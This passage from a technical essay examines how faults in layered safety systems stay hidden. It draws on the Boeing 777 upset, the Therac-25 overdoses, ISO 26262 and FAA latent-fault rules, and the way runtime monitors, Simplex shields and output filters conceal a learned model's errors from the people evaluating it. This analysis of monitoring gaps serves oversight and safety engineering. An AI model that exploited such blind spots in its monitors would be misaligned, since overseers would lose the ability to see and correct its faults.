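If a layer returns a 16-bit number, the number of possible outputs, n, is 65,536, and the predicted rate of masking is negligible. A monitor that can only output "brake" or "don't brake" has n = 2, so the theory predicts that a fault in the monitor will hide an earlier fault in half of the tests that would otherwise have detected the earlier fault.

More tests help if each one gives the monitor a different wrong value. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a faulty monitor hides an earlier fault in all of ten such tests is 1 in 1,024. If the vehicle ahead is 15 m away in every test and the estimator always reports 30 m, ten tests reveal no more than one.

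The figure of one half also assumes that all possible functions are equally likely, which is hard to defend for a monitor. When there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right. Suppose the correct monitor brakes at distances below 20 m, but a faulty estimator doubles every distance. A vehicle 15 m away is then reported at 30 m, the monitor fails to brake, and a test exposes the fault. If a second fault raises the monitor's threshold to 22 m, the test result is the same because 30 m is still above the threshold. If the second fault raises the threshold to 40 m instead, the monitor brakes at exactly the right distances, and no test that checks only its answers can reveal either fault.

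Engineers would arrive at a threshold of 40 m if they adjusted it until the car braked at the right time, even if they didn't know that the estimator was wrong. Tuning one layer against the output of another selects for faults that cancel, so the rate of masking in a tuned system could be far higher than one half.

The theory also predicts more masking when more outputs are acceptable. Suppose a planner can choose from 81 braking levels, from 0 to 8 m/s² in steps of 0.1. If only 4.5 m/s² is correct, the predicted masking rate is 1 in 81, or 1.2%. If the requirement allows any level within 0.5 m/s² of that value, 11 levels qualify and the predicted rate rises to 13.6%.

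Gopinath and colleagues note that a programmer's faulty function is usually a small edit of the correct one, not a random function, and gives the same output for most inputs. If the correct h did not hide the error, a slightly altered h probably won't either, so masking in practice should be rarer than 1/n. They acknowledge that this needs testing on real code.

### Results from real and artificial faults

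Their experiment used 25 open-source Java libraries from the Apache Commons project. For each past change to a library, they made a patch that undid it and applied the patch to the latest version. They kept the patches that made at least one current test fail, then combined them at random into 1,126 pairs and ran the tests again.

For every pair of faults, at least one test that had detected a single fault also detected the combination. Across all the libraries, an estimated 99.9% of the tests that failed for the separate faults still failed for the pair. New failures were rare, with an average of 0.04 additional failing tests per pair. In the mathematics library, up to 64 patches were combined at once. On average, about 220 tests failed for the 64 separate faults, and only 3 of those passed when all the faults were present.

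The 99.9% comes from a regression that gives the most weight to pairs with many failing tests. Suppose 100 tests detect one pair of faults separately and all of them still detect the combination, while 5 tests detect another pair separately and none of them detects the combination. The regression would give 99.75%, although the tests miss one of the two combinations entirely. In the real data, the average number of failing tests per pair in the beanutils library fell by two-thirds when the faults were combined, from 4.8 to 1.6. The library had only five usable patches, and so at most ten pairs, so it hardly affects the overall figure. Gopinath and colleagues also classify 56 of the 1,126 pairs, or 5%, as "subsuming", which in mutation testing means that fewer tests detect the combination than detect its parts.

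Random pairs of patches often affect unrelated code, which leaves little opportunity for masking. Oh and colleagues measured this effect in two small C programs, a parking fee calculator and a task scheduler. They first changed values throughout each program and recorded which other values changed as a result. Then they planted pairs of faults and counted the pairs that were harder to detect than either fault alone. Choosing locations at random produced about 3 such pairs per 1,000. Choosing the locations with the strongest influence on each other produced 66 per 1,000 in the parking program and 54 in the scheduler.

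Many of these pairs were near-duplicates. The 66 pairs in the parking program produced only about 3 different patterns of failing tests, and the 54 in the scheduler about 11. Two small programs are too few to establish a general rate, but the direction of the result is unsurprising. It matters for layered systems because a planner depends on the filter's output at every step, so faults in adjacent layers are more like the strongly connected pairs than the random ones.

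### Testing one fault at a time

Testing one fault at a time is a reasonable way to start with ordinary coding mistakes that tests can already detect. In the Apache libraries, every pair of faults still caused a failure in at least one test that had detected one of the two alone. The other fault may have been hidden in all of its own tests, but repairing the visible fault would expose it, because the tests detected each fault by itself. Engineers could apply the same approach to the code of the filter and the planner, especially if they check each layer's own output.

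Gopinath and colleagues kept only patches that made a test fail, so their sample excludes pairs in which the tests miss each fault on its own. Such pairs matter most when one layer is supposed to absorb another's errors, as with the doubled distance and the weak braking limit. Engineers have to test those layers with both faults present, or check each layer against a requirement strict enough to expose its fault.

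The evidence also does not cover the distance estimator. The argument that real masking is rarer than 1/n assumes that faulty code is a small edit of correct code, but a learned model has no correct version to edit. Its errors also tend to depend on the scene. If fog makes the estimator overstate distances and makes the monitor's own sensor miss the vehicle, the two faults will occur together much more often than they would by chance.

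## How fault-tolerant software keeps a failed part out of sight

On 1 August 2005, a combination of failures caused an in-flight upset on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 shortly after it left Perth for Kuala Lumpur. One of its motion sensors had failed more than four years earlier, but the computer that read the sensors had worked around the failure so well that the airline kept the computer in service. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), explains how a second sensor failure and an old software error brought the first sensor's readings back into use.

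### The Boeing 777 upset

The computer, called an air data inertial reference unit, calculated speed, altitude, attitude and acceleration for the autopilot, the primary flight computer and other systems. It had six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, so it could keep working after one of each failed, which let airlines postpone repairs.

On 13 June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most accelerometers read zero when they fail, but this one gave a high reading. The unit stopped using it and recorded a maintenance message, which mechanics could read on a terminal while the aircraft was on the ground but pilots could not see. Boeing allowed airlines to keep flying with this message and described replacing the unit at that stage as an economic decision, not a safety one. Airlines had to replace the unit within three days only if a message appeared on the cockpit display, and the unit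 sent that message only after a second failure among parts of the same kind. The maintenance message was also so general that the failures of a processor in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005 did not produce a new one.

The unit restarted whenever someone switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on. The maintenance computer's memory still held a record that accelerometer 5 had failed, but the unit's start-up software didn't check that record. After a restart, the software that selected sensors for the flight-control outputs no longer classed accelerometer 5 as faulty, but the accelerometer's readings stayed out of those outputs until another accelerometer failed.

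Accelerometer 6 failed at 17:03 on the day of the upset, as the aircraft climbed through about 36,500 ft on autopilot. The software correctly excluded it but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculation. Within a fraction of a second, the reported vertical acceleration changed from about +1 g to −2.3 g, and the unit marked the false values as valid.

The nose rose to about 18 degrees and the aircraft climbed above 41,000 ft, while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The airspeed display showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the autothrottle responded to the false data by increasing thrust. When the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot, the nose rose again. They flew back to Perth by hand, and the ATSB recorded no injuries.

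The unit also derives groundspeed and position from acceleration, and both stayed correct throughout. The ATSB concluded that the unit still had valid acceleration data and that the problem was in how it processed its outputs.

Another layer made the upset less severe. The primary flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those of an independent backup unit and, for some values, selected a middle value. Boeing had added this function to limit abnormal outputs, and kept it even after analysis and testing during development indicated that such outputs could not occur.

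### Why testing missed the software error

Every version of the software contained the error, up to and including version 07, the one on the aircraft. The manufacturers had tested the software against its original requirements, which did not include the sequence of events that exposed the error. To reveal it, a test would have had to include one accelerometer failing with a high reading, then a restart, then a second large accelerometer failure while the first was still giving its high reading.

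Use in service had not revealed the error either. The unit's manufacturer found four other cases in which two accelerometers had failed in the same unit. None had led to reports of false outputs, apparently because the failed accelerometers had not given similarly high readings.

Version 03 also contained the error, but other functions in the software suppressed its effect. In version 04, released in December 1998, the developers revised those functions to make workshop repairs easier. They did not know about the error, and their changes exposed it again.

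Four weeks after the upset, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to install version 03, which masked the error again, this time deliberately. Version 08 later removed the error, and the manufacturer tested that version by making several internal parts fail and then restarting the unit.

### What the pilots and mechanics could see

Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, accept that masking gives pilots fewer checklists to work through and lets mechanics leave minor repairs until scheduled maintenance. But both groups can then miss the gradual loss of redundancy that Avižienis and colleagues warned about. Manuals and training may not cover what happens when masking stops working, because designers expect it to work.

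The 777's pilots had no checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing's other aircraft types had one, but the 777's redundancy was supposed to rule the condition out. The pitch and roll displays and the standby instruments were correct during the upset, but the crew could not tell which instruments to trust.

Johnson and Holloway point out that the comparison with the backup unit helped, and they don't object to redundancy itself. They want crews to have some view of hidden failures when designers cannot guarantee that a fault-tolerant system will cope. They also argue that a failure in software certified mainly through its development process raises doubts about other software from the same process. The manufacturers did review how the unit's software would handle other events of this type and found no further problems.

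The argument applies better to the pilots than to the mechanics, who did have a message, though nobody had to act on it. Reporting a hidden failure is much more useful when someone has to respond. After the upset, the airline told its crews to check for failed accelerometers before departure. If they found one, they had to make sure the backup unit was working and keep the autopilot off below 500 ft.

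### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

A masked fault can also become dangerous when engineers reuse the faulty layer without the layer that protected against it. This happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

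The Therac-20, an earlier machine that AECL had developed with a French company, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software but decided not to duplicate all of its hardware protection.

Two of the overdoses took place in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The machine could treat patients with either X-rays or electrons, and an operator who typed "x" by mistake could go back and change it to "e". Once the operator reached the bottom of the screen, the software spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets, but it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. If the operator made the correction quickly enough, the screen showed the new mode while some of the machine's settings were still for the old one.

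In the first Tyler accident, the prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses.

After hearing about the accidents, physicists at the University of Chicago looked for the same problem in the Therac-20 they used for teaching. One of them, Frank Borger, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started using the machine. This could happen three times a week and then not at all for months. He found that certain ways of editing the treatment settings were linked to the blown fuses, and traced the failures to the same software fault. On the Therac-20, protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

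Both machines had the same faulty layer f′ but different later layers g, so safe treatments on the Therac-20 were not evidence that the software would be safe on its own. Leveson and Turner draw the same lesson about reuse, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs.

The blown fuses recorded the masking, but at first nobody connected them with a software fault. AECL would have had trouble making the connection too, because its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. AECL's repair plan after the Tyler accidents included a new circuit to shut down the beam independently of the software. That independence is easy to lose because, as Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* about 30 years after the accidents, software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

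### How waiting time increases the risk

The longer a fault stays hidden, the more time a second fault has to combine with it. Suppose fault A occurs at a constant rate λA and stays unreported until an inspection, held every T hours, finds and repairs it. Fault B occurs independently at a rate λB and causes a failure if A is already present. If λA × T is small, the chance that A is present t hours after an inspection is about λA × t. Averaging over the whole interval gives:

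mean failure rate ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λA λB t dt = λA × λB × T/2.

The table uses a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for both faults.

| Hours between inspections (T) | Average chance that A is present | Mean failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 15,000 | 0.075 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

An aircraft flying ten hours a day takes about four years to reach 15,000 hours, roughly as long as accelerometer 5 stayed in the 777 after it failed. The failure rates are only illustrative. With these rates, a fleet flying a million hours a year would have one failure in 2,000 years with the shortest interval and three every four years with the longest. The approximation is slightly too high for the longest interval, where the exact calculation gives 7.1 × 10⁻⁷.

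The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) uses similar arithmetic in a rule about aircraft structures, multiplying the average time an aircraft spends with a failure by the hourly probability of that failure. If inspections are T hours apart, a fault that occurs at a random time between them lasts T/2 hours on average, hence the division by two.

The formula assumes that inspections find every instance of fault A. Suppose a check every 10 hours finds 90% of them, and the other 10% stay hidden until a full inspection at 15,000 hours. The mean failure rate is then:

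10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (0.9 × 10/2 + 0.1 × 15,000/2) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This is only ten times better than having no frequent check, whereas a perfect check would be 1,500 times better. Almost all the remaining risk comes from faults the check can't find.

### The latent-fault metric in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, limits the share of hardware faults that can stay hidden. The hardware part of the standard, ISO (2011), has two related metrics. Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. Let S be the rate of faults that can violate a safety goal on their own, including any that slip past a safety mechanism. Let L be the rate of latent faults, which do harm only in combination with another fault and which neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices in time. Then:

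- single-point fault metric = 1 − S/λ
- latent-fault metric = 1 − L/(λ − S)

The first metric counts a fault as acceptable if it can do harm only in combination with another fault. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* suggests that this is probably why the standard has the second metric.

The target for the latent-fault metric depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The metric should be at least 60% for ASIL B, 80% for C and 90% for D.

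Suppose the hardware of the emergency-braking monitor has 1,000 failures per billion hours, of which 10 can violate a safety goal on their own and 150 are latent. The single-point metric is 99% and the latent-fault metric is 1 − 150/990, or about 85%. The latent-fault metric meets the target for ASIL C but not the 90% target for ASIL D. To reach 90%, the engineers would have to reduce latent failures to 99 per billion hours, for example by adding a self-test at startup.

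Both metrics are ratios, so hardware that fails ten times as often can score the same. The standard therefore also provides a target for the rate of hazards, which for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* describes this rate as an estimate for random hardware failures.

Suppose the monitor's sensor and the estimator's hardware each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a collision follows if the hardware fails after the sensor has failed. If only an annual service can find the sensor failure, and the car drives 400 hours a year, the mean collision rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is above the target. A perfect self-test before every one-hour drive would reduce the rate to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

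### The FAA's rule on latent failures

Until 26 September 2024, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could cause an accident in combination with one other failure. An FAA rule that took effect that day changed this by amending the airworthiness standards for transport aircraft (14 CFR 25.1309).

The strictest part covers catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

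1. Adding more fault tolerance is impractical.
2. If one of the latent failures has already occurred, the average probability that further failures will complete the catastrophe is "remote", which FAA guidance has traditionally taken to mean no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
3. The combined probability of the latent failures that could pair with each active failure is no more than 1 in 1,000.

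The catastrophe as a whole must also be "extremely improbable", which under the guidance means about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. If both failure rates are 10⁻⁵, inspections can be at most 20 hours apart to meet this requirement. The 1-in-1,000 limit alone would allow 100 hours, if the probability of the latent failure is taken as λA × T.

The 1-in-1,000 limit matters more when the second failure is rare. If λB is 10⁻⁷, the overall target alone would allow 2,000 hours between inspections. By the end of that interval, there would be about a 1-in-50 chance that the first failure was present, leaving the aircraft dependent on a single reliable part. The limit keeps the interval at 100 hours.

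The rule also covers any other latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise minimise the time they stay hidden. The FAA had proposed a 1-in-1,000 limit for these failures too, but the avionics company Garmin objected that it would apply regardless of how many further failures were needed to cause an accident. The FAA moved the limit to the guidance as one possible way to comply. If the safety of a design depends on inspections, the manufacturer must list them among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

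### Why the rates don't apply to software defects

Engineers can estimate how often a hardware part breaks by observing many similar parts. A software defect, however, is present in every copy from the day of installation. The term λA × t in the calculation has no meaning for such a defect, because the probability that it is present is 1 from the start. The same is true of a fault in a learned model, since every car with the same weights has the same fault.

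Replacing the accelerometer would have removed the hardware fault from the 777, but a new reference unit with version 07 would have contained the same software error. A restart often helps reveal hardware faults by running a self-test, but here it was one of the conditions for the failure. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* uses the term "systematic" for failures with built-in causes like this software error, and notes that basic redundancy can't prevent them because both copies behave in the same faulty way.

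How often a software defect causes an error depends on how people use the system. In Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses three times a week when new students used it, then ran for months without trouble on the same software. A yearly average would have been a poor prediction for any particular week.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 shows that hardware-style probabilities can mislead. It excluded remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for selecting the wrong mode, without justifying either figure. Leveson and Turner infer that the analysis considered only hardware failures of the computer. Six massive overdoses followed among the eleven machines AECL installed.

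The FAA's rule has a similar gap. Transport Canada commented that the draft definition of "failure" excluded "errors", which in aviation include design mistakes. A manufacturer could therefore calculate the risk of two accelerometer failures correctly and still miss the software error that made the combination dangerous.

One idea in the rule would help with software. The FAA exempts a latent failure from the requirement to eliminate or minimise it if the system still meets its main safety targets when the analysis assumes that the failure has already occurred. Engineers could treat a software defect the same way, by setting its probability to 1 and calculating how likely the remaining hardware failures are. For the 777, they could have assumed that the unit would lose its record of failed sensors at every restart, though it would have been hard to think of that particular defect in advance.

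## How a runtime monitor conceals a learned model's faults

A runtime monitor is a check that runs alongside a learned model while the system operates. An observing monitor reveals the model's faults by reporting violations without changing the output. An enforcing monitor blocks, replaces or overrides any output it classifies as unsafe, so people who see only the system's final behavior don't see those faults.

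The same monitor can either observe or enforce. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway, and a monitor that forecasts whether the aircraft will stray more than 5 m from the line. The monitor only observes if its forecast just warns an operator, but it enforces if the warning triggers an emergency stop. In the second case, someone watching sees the aircraft stop on the runway but has no sign of what the network was about to do.

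### The Simplex architecture

Many enforcing monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller whose safety can't be guaranteed, a simpler fallback controller, and decision logic that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it to test new controllers safely and to update control software on a running system. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

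*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) gives one version of the decision rule:

- applied action = the learned controller's action, if the predicted next state is safe
- applied action = the fallback's action, otherwise

A state counts as safe only if the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from there.

In the driving example, the estimator, filter and planner together act as the learned controller. Suppose the monitor has its own radar and a fallback of full braking at 8 m/s², which it triggers when full braking would leave a gap of less than 2 m. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s from 30 m away, and the estimator doubles every distance.

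1. The planner starts braking at 2.0 m/s². Full braking would still stop the car about 16 m short, so the monitor accepts this.
2. At a gap of 8.7 m, the car is still travelling at 10.3 m/s and the planner requests 4.3 m/s². Full braking would now leave only 2 m.
3. The monitor replaces 4.3 with 8, and the car stops 2 m behind the vehicle.

The drive passes with the monitor, but without it the car would have stopped a hazardous 0.7 m behind the vehicle, as in the earlier example.

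The evidence disappears in the third step. The request for 4.3 m/s² exists only between the planner and the monitor. A log of brake commands records 8 m/s², and a video shows a safe stop. Nobody can infer the request from the command, because a request for no braking would also have become 8 m/s².

Some filters make the smallest change that restores safety instead of switching to a fixed fallback. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) built one for cars that share their positions by radio. Such a filter preserves more of the requested action, but they note that it can still turn many different actions into the same one.

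How long the fallback stays in control also matters. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in traditional Simplex, the fallback never gives control back once it takes over. Somebody would probably notice that. The version in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control once the system is safe and stable. This makes the system more useful, but an intervention may then last only a fraction of a second.

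The architecture also changes what engineers have to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought in which engineers certify controllers they can't verify directly by concentrating verification on the fallback, the monitor and the decision logic. This is sensible, but nobody may then have to check how often the learned controller is wrong. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives a case in which neural networks provably avoided collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally output unsafe commands, which the flight paths alone would not have shown.

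### Counting interventions

An intervention is an occasion when an enforcing monitor changes what the system does. Suppose a model proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions and the monitor stops 99% of these actions. The table gives the expected results of a 20,000-decision test for this model and for one that proposes them five times as often.

| | Original model | Five times worse |
|---|---|---|
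| Unsafe proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Interventions | 19.8 | 99 |
| Visible failures | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of no visible failure | 82% | 37% |

A team that counts only visible failures has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none from the worse model. Seeing one would be only weak evidence that the model is worse, because the original model produces at least one in 18% of such tests. The difference is much clearer in the intervention log, which records 20 interventions for the original model and 99 for the worse one. Chance typically moves the original model's count by only 4 or 5. The team would need about 2 million decisions to see 20 visible failures from the original model.

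These figures treat decisions as independent. But a single foggy approach might produce dozens of unsafe proposals in a row, which engineers should count as one intervention.

False alarms also make changes in the model harder to measure. If the monitor overrides one safe decision in 1,000, the two totals become about 40 and 119, so a fivefold change in the model looks like a threefold one. Engineers therefore need to record the number of interventions, what the model proposed, and what triggered the monitor.

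The log also omits the hazards that the monitor misses. The monitor's coverage is the share of the model's hazardous situations that the monitor detects and averts, here 99%. If coverage fell to 95% with the original model, there would be, on average, 19 interventions and one visible failure. The log would look normal even though the failure rate was five times higher. Coverage can fall in this way when engineers retrain the model.

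### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures, each averaged over the situations in which the system is supposed to work:

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = mission performance without the monitor − mission performance with it

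Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

To apply this to the example, score safety as 0 when the system carries out an unsafe action and 1 otherwise. Score mission performance as 0 when the monitor overrides a safe decision and 1 otherwise. With one false alarm per 1,000 safe decisions, the results are:

| | Original model | Five times worse |
|---|---|---|
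| Safety gain | 0.00099 | 0.00495 |
| Residual hazard | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Hazard without the monitor | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Availability cost | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The safety gain is five times larger only because the model is worse. If a team reported only the gain, the monitor could appear to be getting more valuable when the model was deteriorating.

The scores also depend heavily on what counts as harm. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They added disturbances such as smoke or missing pixels to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car whenever the images had too little contrast or the detections looked implausible. When they scored each image by whether the pedestrian detector was wrong, the safety gain was 0.187, the residual hazard 0.060 and the availability cost 0.065. The monitor seemed to handle about three-quarters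 of the errors with little loss of availability.

The monitor looked much worse when it was scored on accidents instead. Without it, 15% of the simulations would have ended in an accident. It averted half of these but reduced availability by 80%, partly because an alarm ended the drive, so one false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time.

A monitor can make a system less safe. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing area, and the monitor sometimes rejected a good one when there was no better alternative, which could make the safety gain negative. Guerin and colleagues warn that the measures apply only to the model and operating conditions tested.

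### When the monitor does the counting

Violation counts are hard to interpret when they come from the safety layer itself. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into monitors that can modify or block a simulated robot's actions. In the main tests, the monitors changed at most 0.5% of control steps, and the safety layer logged between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per episode. There is no matching count for the robot without the safety layer, and the log can't include hazards that no monitor checks for.

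A separate test suggests how many hazards that could be. Yang and colleagues prepared 70 unsafe scenarios and replayed them through the monitors, which caught 41. With hand-checked translations of the rules, the monitors caught 54, so faulty translation accounts for 13 of the misses. Catching the other 16 would have required kinds of monitor that did not exist yet, such as one to track reactions that give off heat. A log kept by the monitors would have shown none of the 29 missed scenarios.

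Yang and colleagues also rescored completed runs of a pouring task and counted 2.8 violations per episode without the safety layer and 0.6 with it. This comparison is fairer because the same checker scored both versions. They call the checker independent in the main text, but according to an appendix it replays each run through the same compiled monitors, so it probably misses the same violations they do. The paper's headline result, a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, compares two versions of the rule-translation software, not a robot with and without monitors.

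### Policies that learn behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Engineers can add an enforcing monitor, called a shield, to this process so that the policy never carries out an action the shield judges unsafe. As defined in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), the shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.

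Suppose a policy would accelerate with 70% probability, coast with 20% and brake with 10%, and the shield forbids accelerating. The car then coasts two-thirds of the time and brakes one-third. A policy that would accelerate only 1% of the time, coast 66% and brake 33% behaves identically behind the shield.

Shielding prevents accidents during training, but the policy may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield estimated the collision risk of each available path and blocked the dangerous ones. The researchers trained a deliberately reckless player in four ways, then ran 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off.

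| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 925 | 741 |

The four policies' results with the shield on are so close that chance could explain the differences. Without the shield, the best policy has 172 more wins than the worst, and the policy that had the most wins with the shield comes third. The experiment appears to use one trained policy per method, so luck in training may account for some of the 172-win gap.

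*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* covers 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each set-up. The researchers tested every trained agent with its safeguard on and off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft-docking task, one group succeeded in 92% of attempts with the safeguard and 34% without it. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the comparable agents succeeded every time with or without it. Even within one group, some agents came to depend on the safeguard and others didn't, depending on the random seed. A team therefore can't tell from the training method alone whether an agent depends on its safeguard, and has to test that agent with the safeguard off.

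Testing with the shield on can hide a learned policy's failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart. The policy was perfectly safe in the original task, with or without a shield. In a longer version of the task, the shielded system remained 100% safe, but the policy alone was almost never safe.

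Evaluators also test language models with their output filters switched off. A filter that blocks harmful answers protects the user but hides how readily the model produces them.

### Penalising interventions

Training methods can use interventions as a signal. In the docking study, a small penalty for each intervention reduced dependence on the safeguard but did not always eliminate it. After training with the penalty, the success rate in the two-dimensional task was 73% with the safeguard and 46% without it. In a three-dimensional version, the rates were 89% and 92%, so the dependence had disappeared.

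The penalty also helped only partly in Snake. It raised wins without the shield from 698 to 776, but the policy trained without a shield won 870. The researchers suspect that the policy doesn't easily learn the link between the penalty and a crash because the penalty comes too early, when the crash might still be several moves away.

Xu and colleagues make the penalty proportional to how much the filter changes the car's next speed and steering angle, so a small correction is penalised less than an emergency stop. They also trained policies without a filter, using a reward that penalises unsafe proposals. When tested without a filter on the training map, these policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for policies trained with a common time-to-collision reward. On an unfamiliar map, the rates were 0.59 and 1.27. With the filter on, even much worse policies had no collisions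 in their simulations, so counting collisions would not have revealed this improvement.

Other methods prepare the policy to work without the monitor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the policy experiences some of the consequences of its unsafe actions. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains the policy with both a filter and a penalty, then deploys it without the filter.

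### Whether contained errors matter

Arguably, an error is harmless if the monitor always contains it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to work with it. Testing that policy without the filter would measure a system that nobody intends to use. Some errors are harmless even without a monitor. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance.

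The objection is reasonable, but it applies only to the property the monitor checks. An emergency-braking monitor can prevent a collision with the vehicle ahead and still allow a lane change into a gap that the estimator has judged to be twice its real size. Ferreira and colleagues explain why monitors are often narrower than designers would like. For an industrial robot, "do not collide with a human" can be checked simply by comparing the robot's braking distance with a laser reading. A car may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for another vehicle, and a laser alone can't tell them apart.

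Containment also depends on the monitor's assumptions. Xu and colleagues guarantee safety only if the cars move as their model predicts, start from a state in which they can still avoid a collision, and share their positions and routes without delay. In the braking example, the monitor relied on its own radar. If it had used the estimator's doubled distances, it would have intervened only after the planner was already braking at the limit, and the car would still have stopped 0.7 m behind the vehicle.

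Finally, the monitor has to keep working. If it fails, the original model in the earlier example causes 20 failures in 20,000 decisions and the worse model causes 100, even though their expected numbers of visible failures differed by less than one while the monitor worked.

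## How retraining a model changes what its monitor catches

If a monitor averts 99% of the hazards that a controller creates, a better controller would seem certain to make the whole system safer. Safety engineers often put this argument as a multiplication:

accident rate = hazard rate of the controller × (1 − coverage of the monitor)

Suppose the controller in the driving example creates one hazard every 1,000 km and the monitor averts 99% of these hazards. The car then has one accident every 100,000 km.

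This approach is attractive because engineers can measure the two factors separately. Hazards are a hundred times as common as accidents here, so counting them takes far less driving, and engineers can measure coverage by staging hazards in a simulator. When they retrain the controller, they seem to need only a new hazard rate, because the monitor has not changed.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory. A monitor's coverage is an average over the hazards that a particular controller creates. Retraining the controller changes those hazards, so it can change the coverage even if the monitor stays the same.

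### Fewer hazards, more accidents

Suppose a car meets 10,000 traffic situations. In 8,000 of them, such as when the vehicle ahead slows down, the monitor averts 95% of hazards. In the other 2,000, such as when a cyclist comes out from between parked vans, it averts only 30%. The original controller creates a hazard in 1% of both kinds of situation.

| Situations | Hazards before retraining | Hazards after | Share averted | Accidents before | Accidents after |
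|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 easy for the monitor | 80 | 10 | 95% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 hard for the monitor | 20 | 30 | 30% | 14 | 21 |
| All 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 82% before, 46% after | 18 | 21.5 |

Retraining removed 60% of the hazards, but accidents rose by 19%. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still caught 82% of hazards would have predicted 7.2 accidents, about a third of the actual number.

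The increase in accidents comes entirely from the ten additional hard hazards. If the number of hard hazards had stayed at 20, there would have been 14.5 accidents, although coverage would still have fallen to 52%. Coverage can therefore fall without the system becoming more dangerous, because the controller has learned to handle the easy cases by itself. But one extra hard hazard adds as many accidents as 14 easy ones, so a few new hard hazards can cancel out a large reduction in easy ones.

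### The covariance term

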